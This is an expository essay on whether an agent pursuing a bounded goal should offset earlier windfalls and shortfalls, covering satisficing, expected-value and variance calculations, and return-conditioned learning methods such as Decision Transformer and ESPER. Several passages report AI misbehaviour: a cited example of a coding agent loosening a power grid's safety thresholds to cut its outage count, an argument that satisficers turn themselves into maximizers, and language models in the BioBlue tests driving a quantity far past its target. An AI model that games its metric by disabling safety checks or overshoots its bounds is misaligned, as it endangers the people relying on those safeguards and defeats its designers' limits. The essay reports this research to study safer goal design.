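# Should an Agent Compensate for Earlier Luck When Pursuing a Bounded Goal?

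## What a bounded goal is and what counts as luck

A bounded goal is to reach a certain amount of something, or a range, or a probability, beyond which more is not better. A household that wants its rooms at 20 degrees has a bounded goal, unlike an investor who wants as much money as possible. Most goals take many steps to reach, and chance affects those steps, so the agent (the person, organisation or program that makes the choices) may be ahead or behind partway through for reasons outside its control. It can then change its later choices to bring the result back to the intended amount, or carry on as planned.

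An agent has the goal of gathering 15 units over five rounds. In each round it picks an intended amount between 0 and 6, and it receives that amount plus 1 or minus 1, with equal chance. It plans to intend 3 every round, for an expected total of 15. In each of the first three rounds, it receives 4. It now holds 12 units, and if it keeps intending 3 in the last two rounds, it can expect to finish with 18. Should it aim lower in those rounds to finish closer to 15?

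### The terms, in the example

The *total* is the sum of what the agent has received over all rounds of the task. The *target*, here 15, is the value that the total or its expected value is meant to have. An *expected value* is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that intends 3 receives 2 or 4 with equal probability, so the round's expected value is 3.

*Variance* measures how widely results scatter, as the average squared distance from the expected value. Every round in the example misses by exactly 1, so the variance of a round is 1, whatever the agent intends. Variances of independent rounds add up, so the total under the original plan has a variance of 5, and a typical miss (the square root of the variance) is a little over 2 units.

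*Luck* is the difference between what the agent received in a round and what it could expect from its choice. An agent that intends 3 units and receives 4 has had good luck, a *windfall* of 1 unit. An agent that intends 5 and receives 4 has had bad luck, a *shortfall* of 1. Choosing a high amount is not luck, and neither is receiving roughly the amount chosen.

Luck in this sense is also not evidence about the future. With even odds, three windfalls in a row happen one time in eight, and they don't change the chance of a fourth. An agent that doubted the odds could learn something from the run, and a better forecast would be a separate reason to change course. The example treats the odds as known to exclude that reason.

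After three rounds, the agent could go by either of two numbers. The *remaining target* is the target minus what the agent has received so far, which is 15 minus 12, or 3. The *promised amount* is what the agent can expect to collect from here on under the original plan, given the branch reached by chance. With two rounds left at 3 each, that is 6. The difference of 3 units equals the luck so far. Most of the disagreement about earlier luck is over which of these two numbers the agent should use.

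*Compensation* means changing later choices to offset an earlier windfall or shortfall. To compensate fully, the agent would intend 1.5 in each of the last two rounds. Full compensation isn't always possible. An agent that kept intending 3 through four bad rounds would hold 8 units and need 7 more, but it could intend only 6 over the last two rounds.

Decision theorists often model such a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do in every situation, and it may use memory or a random draw. The policy "intend 3 in every round" needs no memory, but an agent can follow the policy "divide what is missing by the number of rounds left" only if it knows its running total.

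Suppose the agent judged at the start that intending 3 throughout was the best plan. Once it has 12 units, it may no longer think so. A plan has *time consistency* if an agent that judged it best at the start still judges it best at every later point the plan can reach.

The *accounting period* is the stretch of time over which the agent adds up windfalls and shortfalls. Here it is five rounds. An agent that started a new total every round would have no earlier luck to offset in round four, while one that repeated the task every week for a year might offset a poor week with a good one.

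*Loss chasing*, finally, means raising stakes or risk after losses in order to win them back. If the first three rounds had brought 2, 2 and 2, an agent that compensated fully would aim for 4.5 in each of the last two. This is not loss chasing, because the scatter stays at plus or minus 1 however high the agent aims. If aiming higher also widened the scatter, full compensation would mean taking bigger gambles after bad luck.

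### Why anyone would stop at enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the economists' picture of a chooser who ranks every possible outcome and takes the best. He argued that people have neither the information nor the computing capacity to do this. He suggested a much simpler scale on which an outcome is either satisfactory or not, with the boundary at what psychologists call the aspiration level. For example, someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer of at least that much.

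This is called *satisficing*. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a modelling paper, contrasts it with maximizing: a maximizer values its options the same way whether or not it has reached its target, while a satisficer changes its behaviour once the outcome is within the acceptable range. Luck can therefore affect what a satisficer does next, because it affects whether the outcome is already in that range.

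Simon also let the aspiration level change. It rises when an individual finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. The compensating agent in the example does the reverse, aiming lower after things have gone well. The two are consistent because Simon's chooser revises its standard as it learns what the environment offers, while the agent with 12 units has learned nothing new about its odds. Its target is still 15, and only the amount it still needs has shrunk.

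An obvious objection to satisficing is that more money is better than less. In *Acting and satisficing* (2015), Tenenbaum argues that a seller may reasonably accept $150,000 rather than hold out for more, but that if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one is plainly irrational. Simon replied to a similar objection that offers often come one at a time, so the seller never has both to choose from. This defends satisficing as a way of searching, but the seller would still prefer more money.

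Having a bounded goal is different from satisficing. In *Rationality within Reason*, Schmidtz (1992) distinguishes satisficing, which concerns how one pursues an end, from moderation, which concerns how much one wants. A diner who satisfices walks down the cafeteria line and takes the first adequate meal. Someone set on being a millionaire by thirty may satisfice and still be immoderate, while someone with modest wants may optimize in meeting them. The agent that should gather 15 units is moderate in this sense, however precisely it calculates how to reach 15. The complaint about the two offers therefore does not apply to it, provided that a sixteenth unit really is no improvement.

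Researchers have proposed bounded goals for artificial agents because they distrust maximization. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) warn that an agent told to maximize a score often does so in unintended ways, through "extreme or nonsensical actions". They instead give the agent an *aspiration*, which is an expected amount, or range of amounts, that it currently aims for. In one of their examples, a shopper should come home with ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mix, at no more than a euro each, and eleven pieces would be no better than ten. Their algorithms keep the expected total within such limits throughout the task.

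Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that know their environment well and maximize a score that only approximates what the designer wants. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent avoids catastrophe only if the score carries an enormous amount of information about the designer's preferences. Roughly, the score must carry enough information to pick out each of many safe outcomes, because any one of them will probably be out of reach. In their example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and is scored partly on the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. Simple or random behaviour is harmless under the same assumptions.

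The proof rests on the strong assumption that the agent can learn nothing about the worth of one outcome from the worth of another, or at best can learn only about outcomes in the same group. The theorem also supports bounded goals less than it might seem to, because it applies to any score that depends on outcomes, including one that awards 1 point for a total of exactly 15 and nothing otherwise. An agent that optimizes as hard as it can for a bounded target is therefore not exempt. The remedy Marklund and colleagues analyse is to limit how hard the agent optimizes by keeping its behaviour close to a harmless default.

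An older online post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gives a simpler example of the same problem. An agent that gets full marks for a fixed number of paperclips may keep recounting them, since each recount makes success slightly more certain. If its goal is instead an *expected* number of 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten. The first goal limits the actual result, while the second limits the expected value, and whether earlier luck matters depends heavily on that choice. The objection in the post's title applies even to the second agent, since becoming a maximizer would also satisfy its goal and nothing in the goal forbids it.

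Some proposals set several bounds at once. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends that AI systems meet several thresholds, none of which can substitute for another, without pushing any single objective to the extreme. It is easier to state such goals than to get an agent to respect them. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to hold a quantity near a set level for 100 steps while random shocks moved it up and down. The models could increase the quantity but not reduce it, so after an upward shock they had to wait for it to fall.

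Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target, but when they had to manage two independent quantities, they often started well and then drove one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. Both are small models from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current systems, but it shows that an agent can handle luck competently for a while and then stop keeping to the bound.

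Whether a windfall is a problem also depends on the reason for the bound. If excess does harm, as with room temperature, 3 extra units are a problem wherever they came from. If excess is useless but harmless, they give the agent a chance to save effort. If the designer set the bound because an agent that optimizes hard for an imperfect measure is dangerous, 3 extra units that arrived by luck may not be a concern. A shortfall could then be more worrying, because the agent would have to optimize harder to make it up.

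### Four possible answers

The agent with 12 units can respond in at least four ways. For each, the table shows what the agent would intend in each of the last two rounds, and what it would intend if the first three rounds had gone equally badly.

| Response | After 4, 4, 4 | After 2, 2, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensate fully | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Do not compensate | 3 | 3 |
| Compensate in part (here by half) | 2.25 | 3.75 |
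| Compensate for shortfalls only | 3 | 4.5 |

The reasoning behind full compensation is that the task was to gather 15 units, and units gained by luck count toward that total like any others. A cook who needs 15 eggs and already has 12 gets 3 more, whether the 12 were bought or were a gift.

The agent that does not compensate can answer that it knew about luck from the start. Its plan averages 15 across everything that could happen, including a run of fours or a run of twos, so neither run calls for a correction. Simon makes a similar calculation for a house seller who knows the probabilities of future offers. The seller should set today's acceptance price equal to what the house can be expected to fetch if it does not sell today, regardless of the offers already turned down. The parallel is imperfect, because a house sells once and nothing accumulates, whereas the 12 units are still there.

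Partial compensation is attractive when changing course is itself disruptive. For example, someone may rely on getting about 3 units a round, and halving the supply at short notice could bother them more than ending up with a total of 16 or 17. Partial compensation may also suit an agent that is unsure whether its instructions referred to the total it actually ends up with or only to the average across possible outcomes.

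Making up shortfalls but keeping windfalls seems natural when 15 is a minimum that someone depends on and a surplus does no harm. A family that needs 15 litres of water is in trouble with 12 and fine with 18. But an agent that does this will collect more than 15 on average, which is a problem if the bound was meant to stop it from gathering too much.

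## How the wording of the goal decides whether earlier luck matters

Which of the four responses is right depends first on what "gather 15 units" means, and the phrase has at least five exact readings. For each reading, the table shows how many units the agent should intend to gather over the last two rounds combined, after three good rounds (12 units held) and after three bad ones (6 units held).

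| Goal | Exact wording | After 4, 4, 4 | After 2, 2, 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per-round goal | Expect 3 units in every round | 6 | 6 |
| Starting average | Before round one, the expected total is 15 | Whatever the plan prescribed | Whatever the plan prescribed |
| Renewed average | After every round, the expected total is still 15 | 3 | 9 |
| Closest total | Make the expected squared distance between the total and 15 as small as possible | 3 | 9 |
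| Minimum | Get at least 15; any surplus is worthless | At least 4 | At least 10 |

The minimum needs one extra unit because the last round can still fall short by 1.

### Goals that ignore the past

An agent that wants as much as possible on average can ignore its running total when choosing between the same options. Suppose it can choose between an expected 6 units and an expected 9 over the last two rounds. If it holds 12, it will finish with 18 or 21 on average, and if it holds 6, with 12 or 15. The second option is better by 3 units in both cases. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) write this as an equation in which the best expected total equals what the agent already holds plus the best expected amount still to come. Earlier luck does matter if it changes the options, for example because earlier income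 pays for a better tool or a full storeroom leaves no space.

An agent that wants exactly 15 units ranks its options according to what it already has. If it has 12, it prefers receiving 3 more to receiving 9 more, and if it has 6, it prefers receiving 9. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) studies agents that maximize the expected value of some function of their total. It proves that such an agent can find its best policy by planning backwards from the last round, with no record of what it has received, only if the function is linear or exponential. With a linear function, past receipts add the same amount to the value of every option, and with an exponential one they multiply it by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A function that peaks or goes flat at 15 is neither linear nor exponential, so an agent that cares about its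 actual total in this bounded way has to take account of what it already has.

The per-round goal avoids this because it applies to each round separately, not to the total, so the agent has nothing to make up. Similarly, if a room was two degrees too warm in the morning, making it two degrees too cold in the evening is no improvement.

Past misses can still matter under per-round targets, depending on how the harm adds up. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a decision-maker who has a target in each period and cannot cancel a shortfall with a later surplus. The harm is a convex function of the total shortfall, so each missing unit hurts at least as much as the one before. If the harm is the square of the total, for instance, the first missing unit adds 1 to the harm and the fourth adds 7 (16 minus 9). After three bad rounds, such an agent should take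 more care to avoid a fourth, even though it can't repair the first three.

### An average, calculated once or after every round

The goal "Make the expected total 15" is ambiguous, because the agent can calculate the expected total once, before round one, or recalculate it after each round from what it has received so far.

If the agent calculates only once, a wide range of policies meets the goal. Intending 3 in every round gives an expected total of 15. Because windfalls and shortfalls are equally likely, so does intending 2 after every windfall and 4 after every shortfall, or the reverse. The agent could even toss a coin at the start and intend either 6 in every round or 0 in every round. The expected total would still be 15, although the actual total would be near 30 or near 0.

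The online post *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* uses this kind of coin toss to prove that an agent can always meet a feasible expected total. It then rejects the method as catastrophic for safety, because an agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

A goal set on the starting average, the total expected before the first round, permits compensation but never requires it. Dima and colleagues rely on a known result that every policy with memory has a counterpart without memory that takes each action in each state equally often on average, and so has the same expected total. In the example, the agent that offsets its errors intends 3 in the first round and then 2 or 4, with equal chance, in each later round. The matching policy without memory also starts with 3 but picks 2 or 4 at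 random in each later round, with equal chance and regardless of past errors, and its expected total is also 15.

Meeting a goal only on average may be good enough if someone else compensates for earlier luck. In *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm*, a household eats 21 apples a week, likes to keep about 5 in reserve and sends an AI butler shopping. The household orders 21 + (5 − x) apples, where x is the current stock, and the butler has to meet the order only on average. If the butler comes home with 3 too few, the household's next order will be 3 larger, so the butler doesn't have to compensate.

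The renewed average is much stricter. An agent with 12 units must expect exactly 3 more from the last two rounds. It can intend 1.5 in each, or 1 in the fourth round and about 2 in the fifth. Before the last round, it must intend exactly what is missing. The renewed average therefore requires the agent to compensate fully for earlier luck by the end, though not immediately. An agent that chose to intend 3 in every round because of the starting average would have to drop that plan as soon as it recalculated.

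### How much compensation narrows the total

Without compensation, five errors of plus or minus 1 add up. They can occur in 32 equally likely sequences. In 20 of these, the total misses the target of 15 by 1; in 10 it misses by 3, and in 2 it misses by 5. The total is therefore within 1 of the target in 62.5% of cases. The variance is 5, as before.

Now let the agent offset each error in the next round, and call the errors e₁ to e₅. The first round brings 3 + e₁. In the second round the agent intends 3 − e₁ and receives 3 − e₁ + e₂, in the third it receives 3 − e₂ + e₃, and so on. In the sum, every error except the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

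total = 15 + e₅

The total is always 14 or 16, and its variance is 1. No policy can achieve a lower variance, because the agent can't offset the error in the final round. The agent never has to aim for less than 2 or more than 4 in any round, although the amounts it receives vary more from round to round.

The table compares this with the other policies, all of which have an expected total of 15.

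| Policy | Variance of the total | Chance of landing within 1 of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offset each error in the next round | 1 | 100% |
| Intend 3 four times, then correct as far as possible | 1.125 | 93.75% |
| Intend 3 throughout | 5 | 62.5% |
| Intend 4 after a windfall, 2 after a shortfall | 17 | 37.5% |
| Toss a coin, then intend all 6s or all 0s | 230 | 0% |

Waiting until the last round to correct works almost as well as correcting at once. It fails only when luck goes the same way in all of the first four rounds, which happens one time in eight. The agent would then have to intend 7 or −1, but it can't go above 6 or below 0.

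Compensation helps more in longer tasks. Over 100 rounds, an agent that never compensates typically misses by about 10 units, while one that offsets every error still misses by 1. This assumes that the agent sees each error before choosing again and that the errors are independent.

### Getting as close as possible

An agent with the closest-total goal minimizes the expected squared distance from 15, which equals the variance of the total plus the square of the gap between the expected total and 15. In the example, the last round adds a variance of 1 whatever the agent does, so the agent should intend exactly the amount still missing from 15, as the renewed average also requires.

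The two goals can require different choices when some options have more variable outcomes than others. Suppose the agent needs 3 units in the last round and can take either a sure 2 or a gamble that pays 1 or 5 with equal chance. The renewed average requires the gamble, because its expected value is 3. An agent that wants to be close takes the sure 2, because it misses by only 1, while the gamble misses by 2 either way, for a squared distance of 4 instead of 1.

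Something similar happens if the scatter grows with the amount. Suppose an agent that intends x receives x plus or minus a third of x, and it needs 6 in the last round. If it intends 6, it receives 4 or 8, and the expected squared distance from 6 is 4. If it intends 5.4, it receives 3.6 or 7.2, and the expected squared distance falls to 3.6, the minimum. In general, the agent minimizes (x − r)² + x²/9, where r is the amount still missing. This gives x = 0.9r, so the agent aims for 90% of what is missing and expects to end slightly short.

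Investors face this problem because a larger bet on shares carries more risk. *Are target date funds dinosaurs?* (2017), a paper on retirement saving, examines a strategy that keeps adjusting the portfolio to aim at a fixed final wealth. No other strategy with the same average final wealth has a smaller variance. But that average is below the target, so a saver who needs a certain amount on average has to aim higher. By the same logic, the agent above would have to aim at 6.67 to average 6.

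Squared distance also counts an overshoot as heavily as an equal undershoot. An agent that holds 17 units before the last round should get rid of 2 if it can. In investing, this can produce absurd advice. *Skewed target range strategy for multiperiod portfolio optimization* (2017) sets an upper limit on the final wealth that counts, and notes that after an overshoot the optimal strategy may be to buy the assets most likely to fall. The remedy is to put just enough into a risk-free investment to reach the limit and withdraw the rest.

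Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, found the same tendency in agents that do want more. Their agents maximize the expected total minus λ times its variance. Once such an agent has collected more than a computable amount, its best policy is to collect as little as possible from then on. Each further unit moves an already high total further from the average, and the variance grows with the square of that distance.

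### Getting at least 15

An agent with a minimum to reach, such as 15, must make up shortfalls. If it holds 6 after three bad rounds and keeps intending 3 a round, it will finish with 14 at most. To be sure of reaching 15, it must intend at least 1 more than it still needs in the last round. If it intends exactly that much, it will finish with 15 or 17. An agent that holds 12 can safely continue at 3 a round or ease off, and one that holds 17 has no reason to give anything back.

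An agent that compensates for earlier luck can guarantee the minimum while collecting less on average. An agent that can't adjust along the way has to allow for five shortfalls in a row, so it must intend 4 in every round and will collect 20 on average. One that can adjust needs an average of only 16. But the goal gives no reason to prefer the lower average. An agent that intends 6 in every round will collect at least 25, so it also meets the minimum with certainty. If that is unwanted, the goal also needs an upper limit or a penalty for effort.

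It matters that the minimum is a fixed number. In *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke (2024) looked for a penalty that discourages bad results without making an agent refuse further gains after good luck. They found that an agent penalized for the square of its shortfall below the average can still refuse those gains.

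For example, an agent may have two equally likely branches, one that brings 10 units and one that brings 20, with the option of taking 2 more on the lucky branch. Taking them raises the average from 15 to 16. The unlucky branch still brings 10, but that is now 6 below the average instead of 5. The average squared shortfall rises from 12.5 to 18, so an agent with a large enough penalty factor declines the 2 units.

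With a fixed threshold of 15, the unlucky branch is 5 short either way, so the agent collects those 5. Baier and colleagues proved that an agent with a fixed threshold can always keep maximizing after passing it. They consider this desirable, and it is if more is better or at least harmless. If excess does damage, the agent that stops collecting after a windfall is behaving as it should.

The minimum also doesn't specify how bad it is to fall short. The agent here wants to keep the expected shortfall small. An agent that cares only about its chance of reaching 15 would treat 14 and 4 as equally bad, and might gamble when it is behind.

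People may not keep to one minimum throughout a task. Hoffmann, Henry and Kalogeras (2013), in *Aspirations as reference points*, asked 172 people to state an aspiration and then make six successive risky choices. Participants mainly compared their position with the aspiration in the early choices, and with their starting wealth in the later ones. Someone who begins by trying to reach 15 may end by trying not to fall below their starting wealth, and would then need to respond differently to the same earlier luck.

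### Goals stated as a range

Many real instructions allow some leeway, such as "between 14 and 16". Here too, it matters whether the range applies to the expected total or the actual one. An agent can put the expected total in the range by intending 3 each time, or by tossing a coin to choose between all 6s and all 0s. But only an agent that compensates for earlier luck can be sure the actual total will fall in the range.

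If the goal allows a wide range for the actual total, the agent can usually ignore earlier luck. Suppose any total from 12 to 18 is acceptable. The agent can then intend 3 units in each of the first four rounds, whatever happens. It has to change its intention in the last round only if the first four all came out high or all came out low, which happens in one case out of eight. If they all came out high, it has 16 units and must intend no more than 1. If they all came out low, it has 8 and must intend at least 5.

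Stuart Armstrong's post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* describes a *doubly bounded satisficer*, an agent that scores outcomes with a utility function and acts so that its expected utility lies between a lower and an upper bound. It generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, because that could push its expected utility above the upper bound. When chance plays no part, it behaves like an agent that assigns 1 to outcomes whose utility is within the bounds and 0 to all others.

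When chance is involved, an agent's expected utility can differ from the utility it actually gets. In Armstrong's example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks one as its utility. Picking at random gives an expected utility of 1/2, and always picking the higher gives 2/3. If the goal is to keep expected utility within tight bounds around 1/2, picking at random achieves it, even though the agent may end up with 0.05 or 0.95.

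Armstrong also considers a mixed policy: pick the higher number if both are above 1/2, and otherwise pick at random. The post gives its expected utility as 19/48, which can't be right, since the policy never does worse than picking at random. The correct value is (1/4)(5/6) + (1/2)(1/2) + (1/4)(1/4) = 25/48. The error doesn't affect the argument. If the bounds lie tightly around 25/48, this policy meets the goal, yet it doesn't maximize any natural score.

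The doubly bounded satisficer has the same ambiguity as the expected total. Whether it should compensate depends on when it calculates the expectation, which its two bounds don't specify. Armstrong adds that such an agent may prefer not to receive information if it can't commit in advance to ignoring it. In the five-round task, an agent that keeps its expected total between 14 and 16 and intends 3 in every round has an expected total of 15 as long as it doesn't look at its results. If it looks after three windfalls, its expected total is 18, so it has to change its plan.

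### Bad luck or a bad forecast

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its odds. If it doesn't, three shortfalls in a row may mean that rounds yield less on average than it expected, which is a separate reason to aim higher.

Suppose the agent receives 2, 2 and 2, and discovers that every round brings exactly 1 less than it intends. If it only corrects its forecast, it will intend 4 in each remaining round to receive 3. If it only compensates, it will intend 4.5, as before. If it does both, it will intend 5.5, because correcting the forecast adds 1 unit a round and compensating adds 1.5.

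The agent should correct its forecast under any of the five goals. Even with the per-round goal, which doesn't require it to compensate for earlier luck, it has to intend 4 if it wants to receive 3. It also needs a correct forecast to rely on the guarantee for expected totals, because the proof in *aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* assumes that the agent's model correctly predicts how likely each result is.

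The discovery also changes what counts as luck. By the corrected odds, the agent should have expected 2 units a round, which is what it got. It fell short because its plan was wrong, not because it was unlucky: intending 3 five times would have brought 10 units, not 15. So even an agent that only wants the right starting average has a case for making up the missing 3 units, because otherwise its expected total was never 15 by the correct odds. The goal could instead refer to what the agent believed at the start, but then the agent met it before doing anything, which seems too easy.

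The agent will seldom be certain whether the rounds are faulty. Suppose it initially gave a 10% chance that every round falls short by exactly 1. Three shortfalls in a row have a probability of 1 if the rounds are faulty and 1/8 if the odds are even. After seeing them, the agent should raise the chance of a fault to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8), or about 47%. A fourth shortfall would raise it to 64%, and a single windfall would rule out the fault.

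## Keeping an account of what remains to be done

The agent has to keep a record to use either the remaining target or the promised amount, and it needs different knowledge for each record.

### How each record changes

The agent can update the remaining target just by subtracting what it receives, without needing a plan or knowing its odds.

The promised amount, w, depends on a plan. At every point it has to satisfy this condition:

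w = expected value of (next receipt + next promised amount)

If the plan is to intend 3 in every round, w starts at 15 and goes to 12, 9, 6, 3 and 0, however lucky the agent is.

The condition comes from dynamic contract theory, a branch of economics that studies long-term agreements. For example, an employer promises a worker an expected payoff from the rest of the job, and must then choose pay and later promises that average out to that payoff. Economists call this requirement *promise-keeping*. An employer who keeps track of the promised payoff can design the contract one period at a time, without looking back at the whole history of the job. *Contracting over persistent information* (2020) cites Spear and Srivastava (1987) for this method.

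Promise-keeping fixes only the average of the next promised amounts, so it allows several responses to luck. Suppose the agent intends 3 in the first round and receives 4 or 2. The next promised amount must average 12, and each of these plans achieves that:

| Plan | Promised after receiving 4 | Promised after receiving 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore luck | 12 | 12 |
| Compensate by half | 11.5 | 12.5 |
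| Compensate fully | 11 | 13 |
| Reinforce luck | 13 | 11 |

When an agent compensates fully for earlier luck, the amount it is promised equals its remaining target, so aiming for that target is one way of keeping the promise, as long as the agent can collect it. Employers often have reason to reinforce luck instead. If they can't see how hard someone works, they may promise more after good results to encourage effort, even though some of those results come from luck.

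A promise also has to be feasible. With two rounds left, the agent can expect to collect between 0 and 12 units, so it could not keep a promise of 14. Contracts have similar limits. In *A continuous-time dynamic contracting problem with limited liability and finite horizon* (2026), a lower limit on the worker's final payment also restricts the expected wage at every earlier date.

### A case where the records differ

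If every round brought exactly what the agent intended, both records would fall by 3 a round and stay equal. When chance affects the results, the records can differ before the agent has received anything.

Suppose an agent should collect 10 units on average and, depending on the weather, can reach one of two valleys with equal probability. The rich valley has 14 units and the poor one has 6. The only plan with an expected total of 10 is to take everything in whichever valley the agent reaches. The promised amount is therefore 14 in the rich valley and 6 in the poor one, while the remaining target is 10 in both.

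An agent that aims for the remaining target takes 10 units in the rich valley and 6 in the poor one, which averages only 8. It hits 10 half the time and otherwise misses by 4, whereas the other agent always misses by 4. But the first agent fails to meet a goal of averaging 10, as calculated at the start. To meet that goal, an agent has to take more than 10 in the rich valley to make up for falling short in the poor one.

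The agent needs its running total to know the remaining target, but it can use the plan and its current situation to work out a promised amount that isn't adjusted for earlier luck. Dima and colleagues' aspiration-based agents carry a promised amount, or a range of amounts, from one state to the next.

### Adding the running total to the state

Marthe and colleagues show that an agent with a bounded goal for its actual total can't in general plan backwards without a record of its receipts. The designer can fix this by including the running total in the state. Suppose two histories both leave the agent with 12 units before round four. The agent has the same options and the same possible final totals in both cases, so a goal that depends only on the final total ranks the options identically, and the agent doesn't need to remember the individual receipts.

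The agent can then plan one round at a time, starting from the last. For the closest-total goal, an agent with 9 to 15 units before the last round intends exactly what is missing and has an expected squared miss of 1. With 8 units it needs 7 but can intend only 6, so the expected squared miss is 2. After calculating this figure for every running total, the agent can find the best choice in round four. With 12 units, any intention from 0 to 2 is equally good, because the last round can still correct the result. The agent then repeats the calculation for rounds three, two and one.

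The drawback is a larger number of states. If the agent intends only whole numbers, it can reach the last round with any total from −4 to 28, so that round has 33 possible states instead of one.

Ávila Pires and colleagues call the running total *stock* and build on work by Bäuerle and Ott (2011), who used it to limit the risk of very bad totals. An agent's stock can start at minus the target, so that its task is always to reach zero. The same agent can then pursue different targets, collecting three apples when its stock starts at −3 and two when it starts at −2. Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained a single agent to reach specific scores in the video game Pong, using the starting stock to set the target.

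For tasks with a fixed number of rounds in which all units count equally, they prove that the method works whenever the goal is to maximize the expected value of some function of the total. Such goals include getting close to 15, getting at least 15 and landing in a range. If later units count for less, the agent has to adjust its stock each round. For example, if each round's units count for 90% of those in the round before, an agent that is 10 units short and receives nothing will need about 11.1 units in the next round.

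The guarantee is weaker for tasks that can go on forever. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants any total above zero. At each step it can take a unit and finish, or wait. Taking the unit later satisfies the goal just as well, so waiting one more step never looks worse. Unless there is a deadline, an agent that plans step by step may therefore wait forever, even though its record is correct throughout.

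### Agents that subtract what they receive

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the remaining target an input to a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The researchers take recorded runs of a task and label each step with its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards the run collected from that point on. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the return-to-go, the current state and the recent history.

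To use the network, someone requests a total reward. After each action, the program reduces the request by the reward received. In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained a network only on random walks through a graph, and it found the shortest paths when they requested the highest possible total reward.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the subtraction as closed-loop control, meaning that the agent adjusts to what has happened. It also warns that a low request may lead the network to imitate mediocre runs, while a very high one may fall outside its data. The network needs only the latest request. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) points out that successive requests differ only by rewards already received, which add nothing useful if the rest of the history already describes the current situation.

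But subtracting correctly doesn't ensure that the agent collects what is left. The network imitates runs in which the agent received the requested amount, whether it aimed for that amount or got it by luck. Suppose the network has one round left and a request of 3, and the agents in its data intended only whole numbers. Since every receipt is 1 above or below the intention, only agents that intended 2 or 4 can have received 3. If both were equally common, the network intends 2 half the time and 4 half the time. It never intends 3, which would be best, so its expected squared miss is 2 instead of 1.

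The data can also bias the average. If agents intended 4 twice as often as 2, the network intends 4 two-thirds of the time and receives 3.33 on average. *Learning from Failures* (2026) gives the general formula for an agent that imitates successful runs:

new probability of an action = old probability × chance of success after that action ÷ overall chance of success

An action can therefore be frequent in the new policy because it works well or because it was common in the data.

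### Mistaking luck for skill

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed how badly this can go. Its simplest task has three actions, each chosen a third of the time in the data. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third is a gamble that never gives exactly 1.

Suppose a user requests a return of 1. Of the recorded runs that received 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the gamble that averages −2.5. An agent that imitates them receives, on average:

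2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data doesn't help, because lucky gambles really are a third of the runs that received 1. The agent copies the choice to gamble, but the outcome still depends on chance.

This result is less damning for a bounded goal than it looks. Imitation raises the chance of receiving exactly 1 from 50% in the data to 83%, which helps an agent that only wants to maximize that chance. The safe action would still be better because it raises the chance to 100%, and an agent that wants to stay close to 1 has good reason to avoid large losses.

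As a remedy, Paster and colleagues propose ESPER, which replaces each run's actual return with an average that leaves out luck. A neural network first sorts the recorded runs into groups. It is trained to form groups that help predict the agent's actions but don't help predict the environment's random outcomes. In the gambling task, a good grouping puts all runs with the same action together, whether they won or lost. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average return and trains an agent on those labels. Only the safe action now has the label 1, so an agent asked for a return of 1 takes that action.

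These labels give the expected future return from a way of behaving, so they resemble promised amounts. An agent that follows them consistently should therefore not lower its request just because it won a gamble. If it subtracts the winnings, its request becomes a remaining target again.

Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a method that estimates the value of each action. They tested the methods on the gambling task, the board game Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes failed to block one column, and a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. The table shows each method's best average result, where the highest possible is 1.

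| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The 0.8 for Connect Four is probably an error. The paper's text gives 0.2 as the limit for return-conditioned agents, and a similar agent with a simpler network scored 0.24. ESPER did better even if the 0.8 is correct.

They also proved that an imitating agent reliably gets what is requested only if the request carries no information about how chance turned out in the recorded runs. The team behind a competing method found an error in an early version of the proof. The corrected guarantee applies only to agents that remember their history, although Paster and colleagues report that agents without this memory did well in practice.

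### What later work found

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) introduced the competing method. The method describes each run by a learned summary that may contain information about the agent's future actions but not about random rewards or events. Yang and colleagues objected that ESPER didn't handle random rewards and could fail to distinguish very different behaviours that had the same average return. If their own method learns perfectly from representative data, the return it predicts for a summary equals the average return the agent will get.

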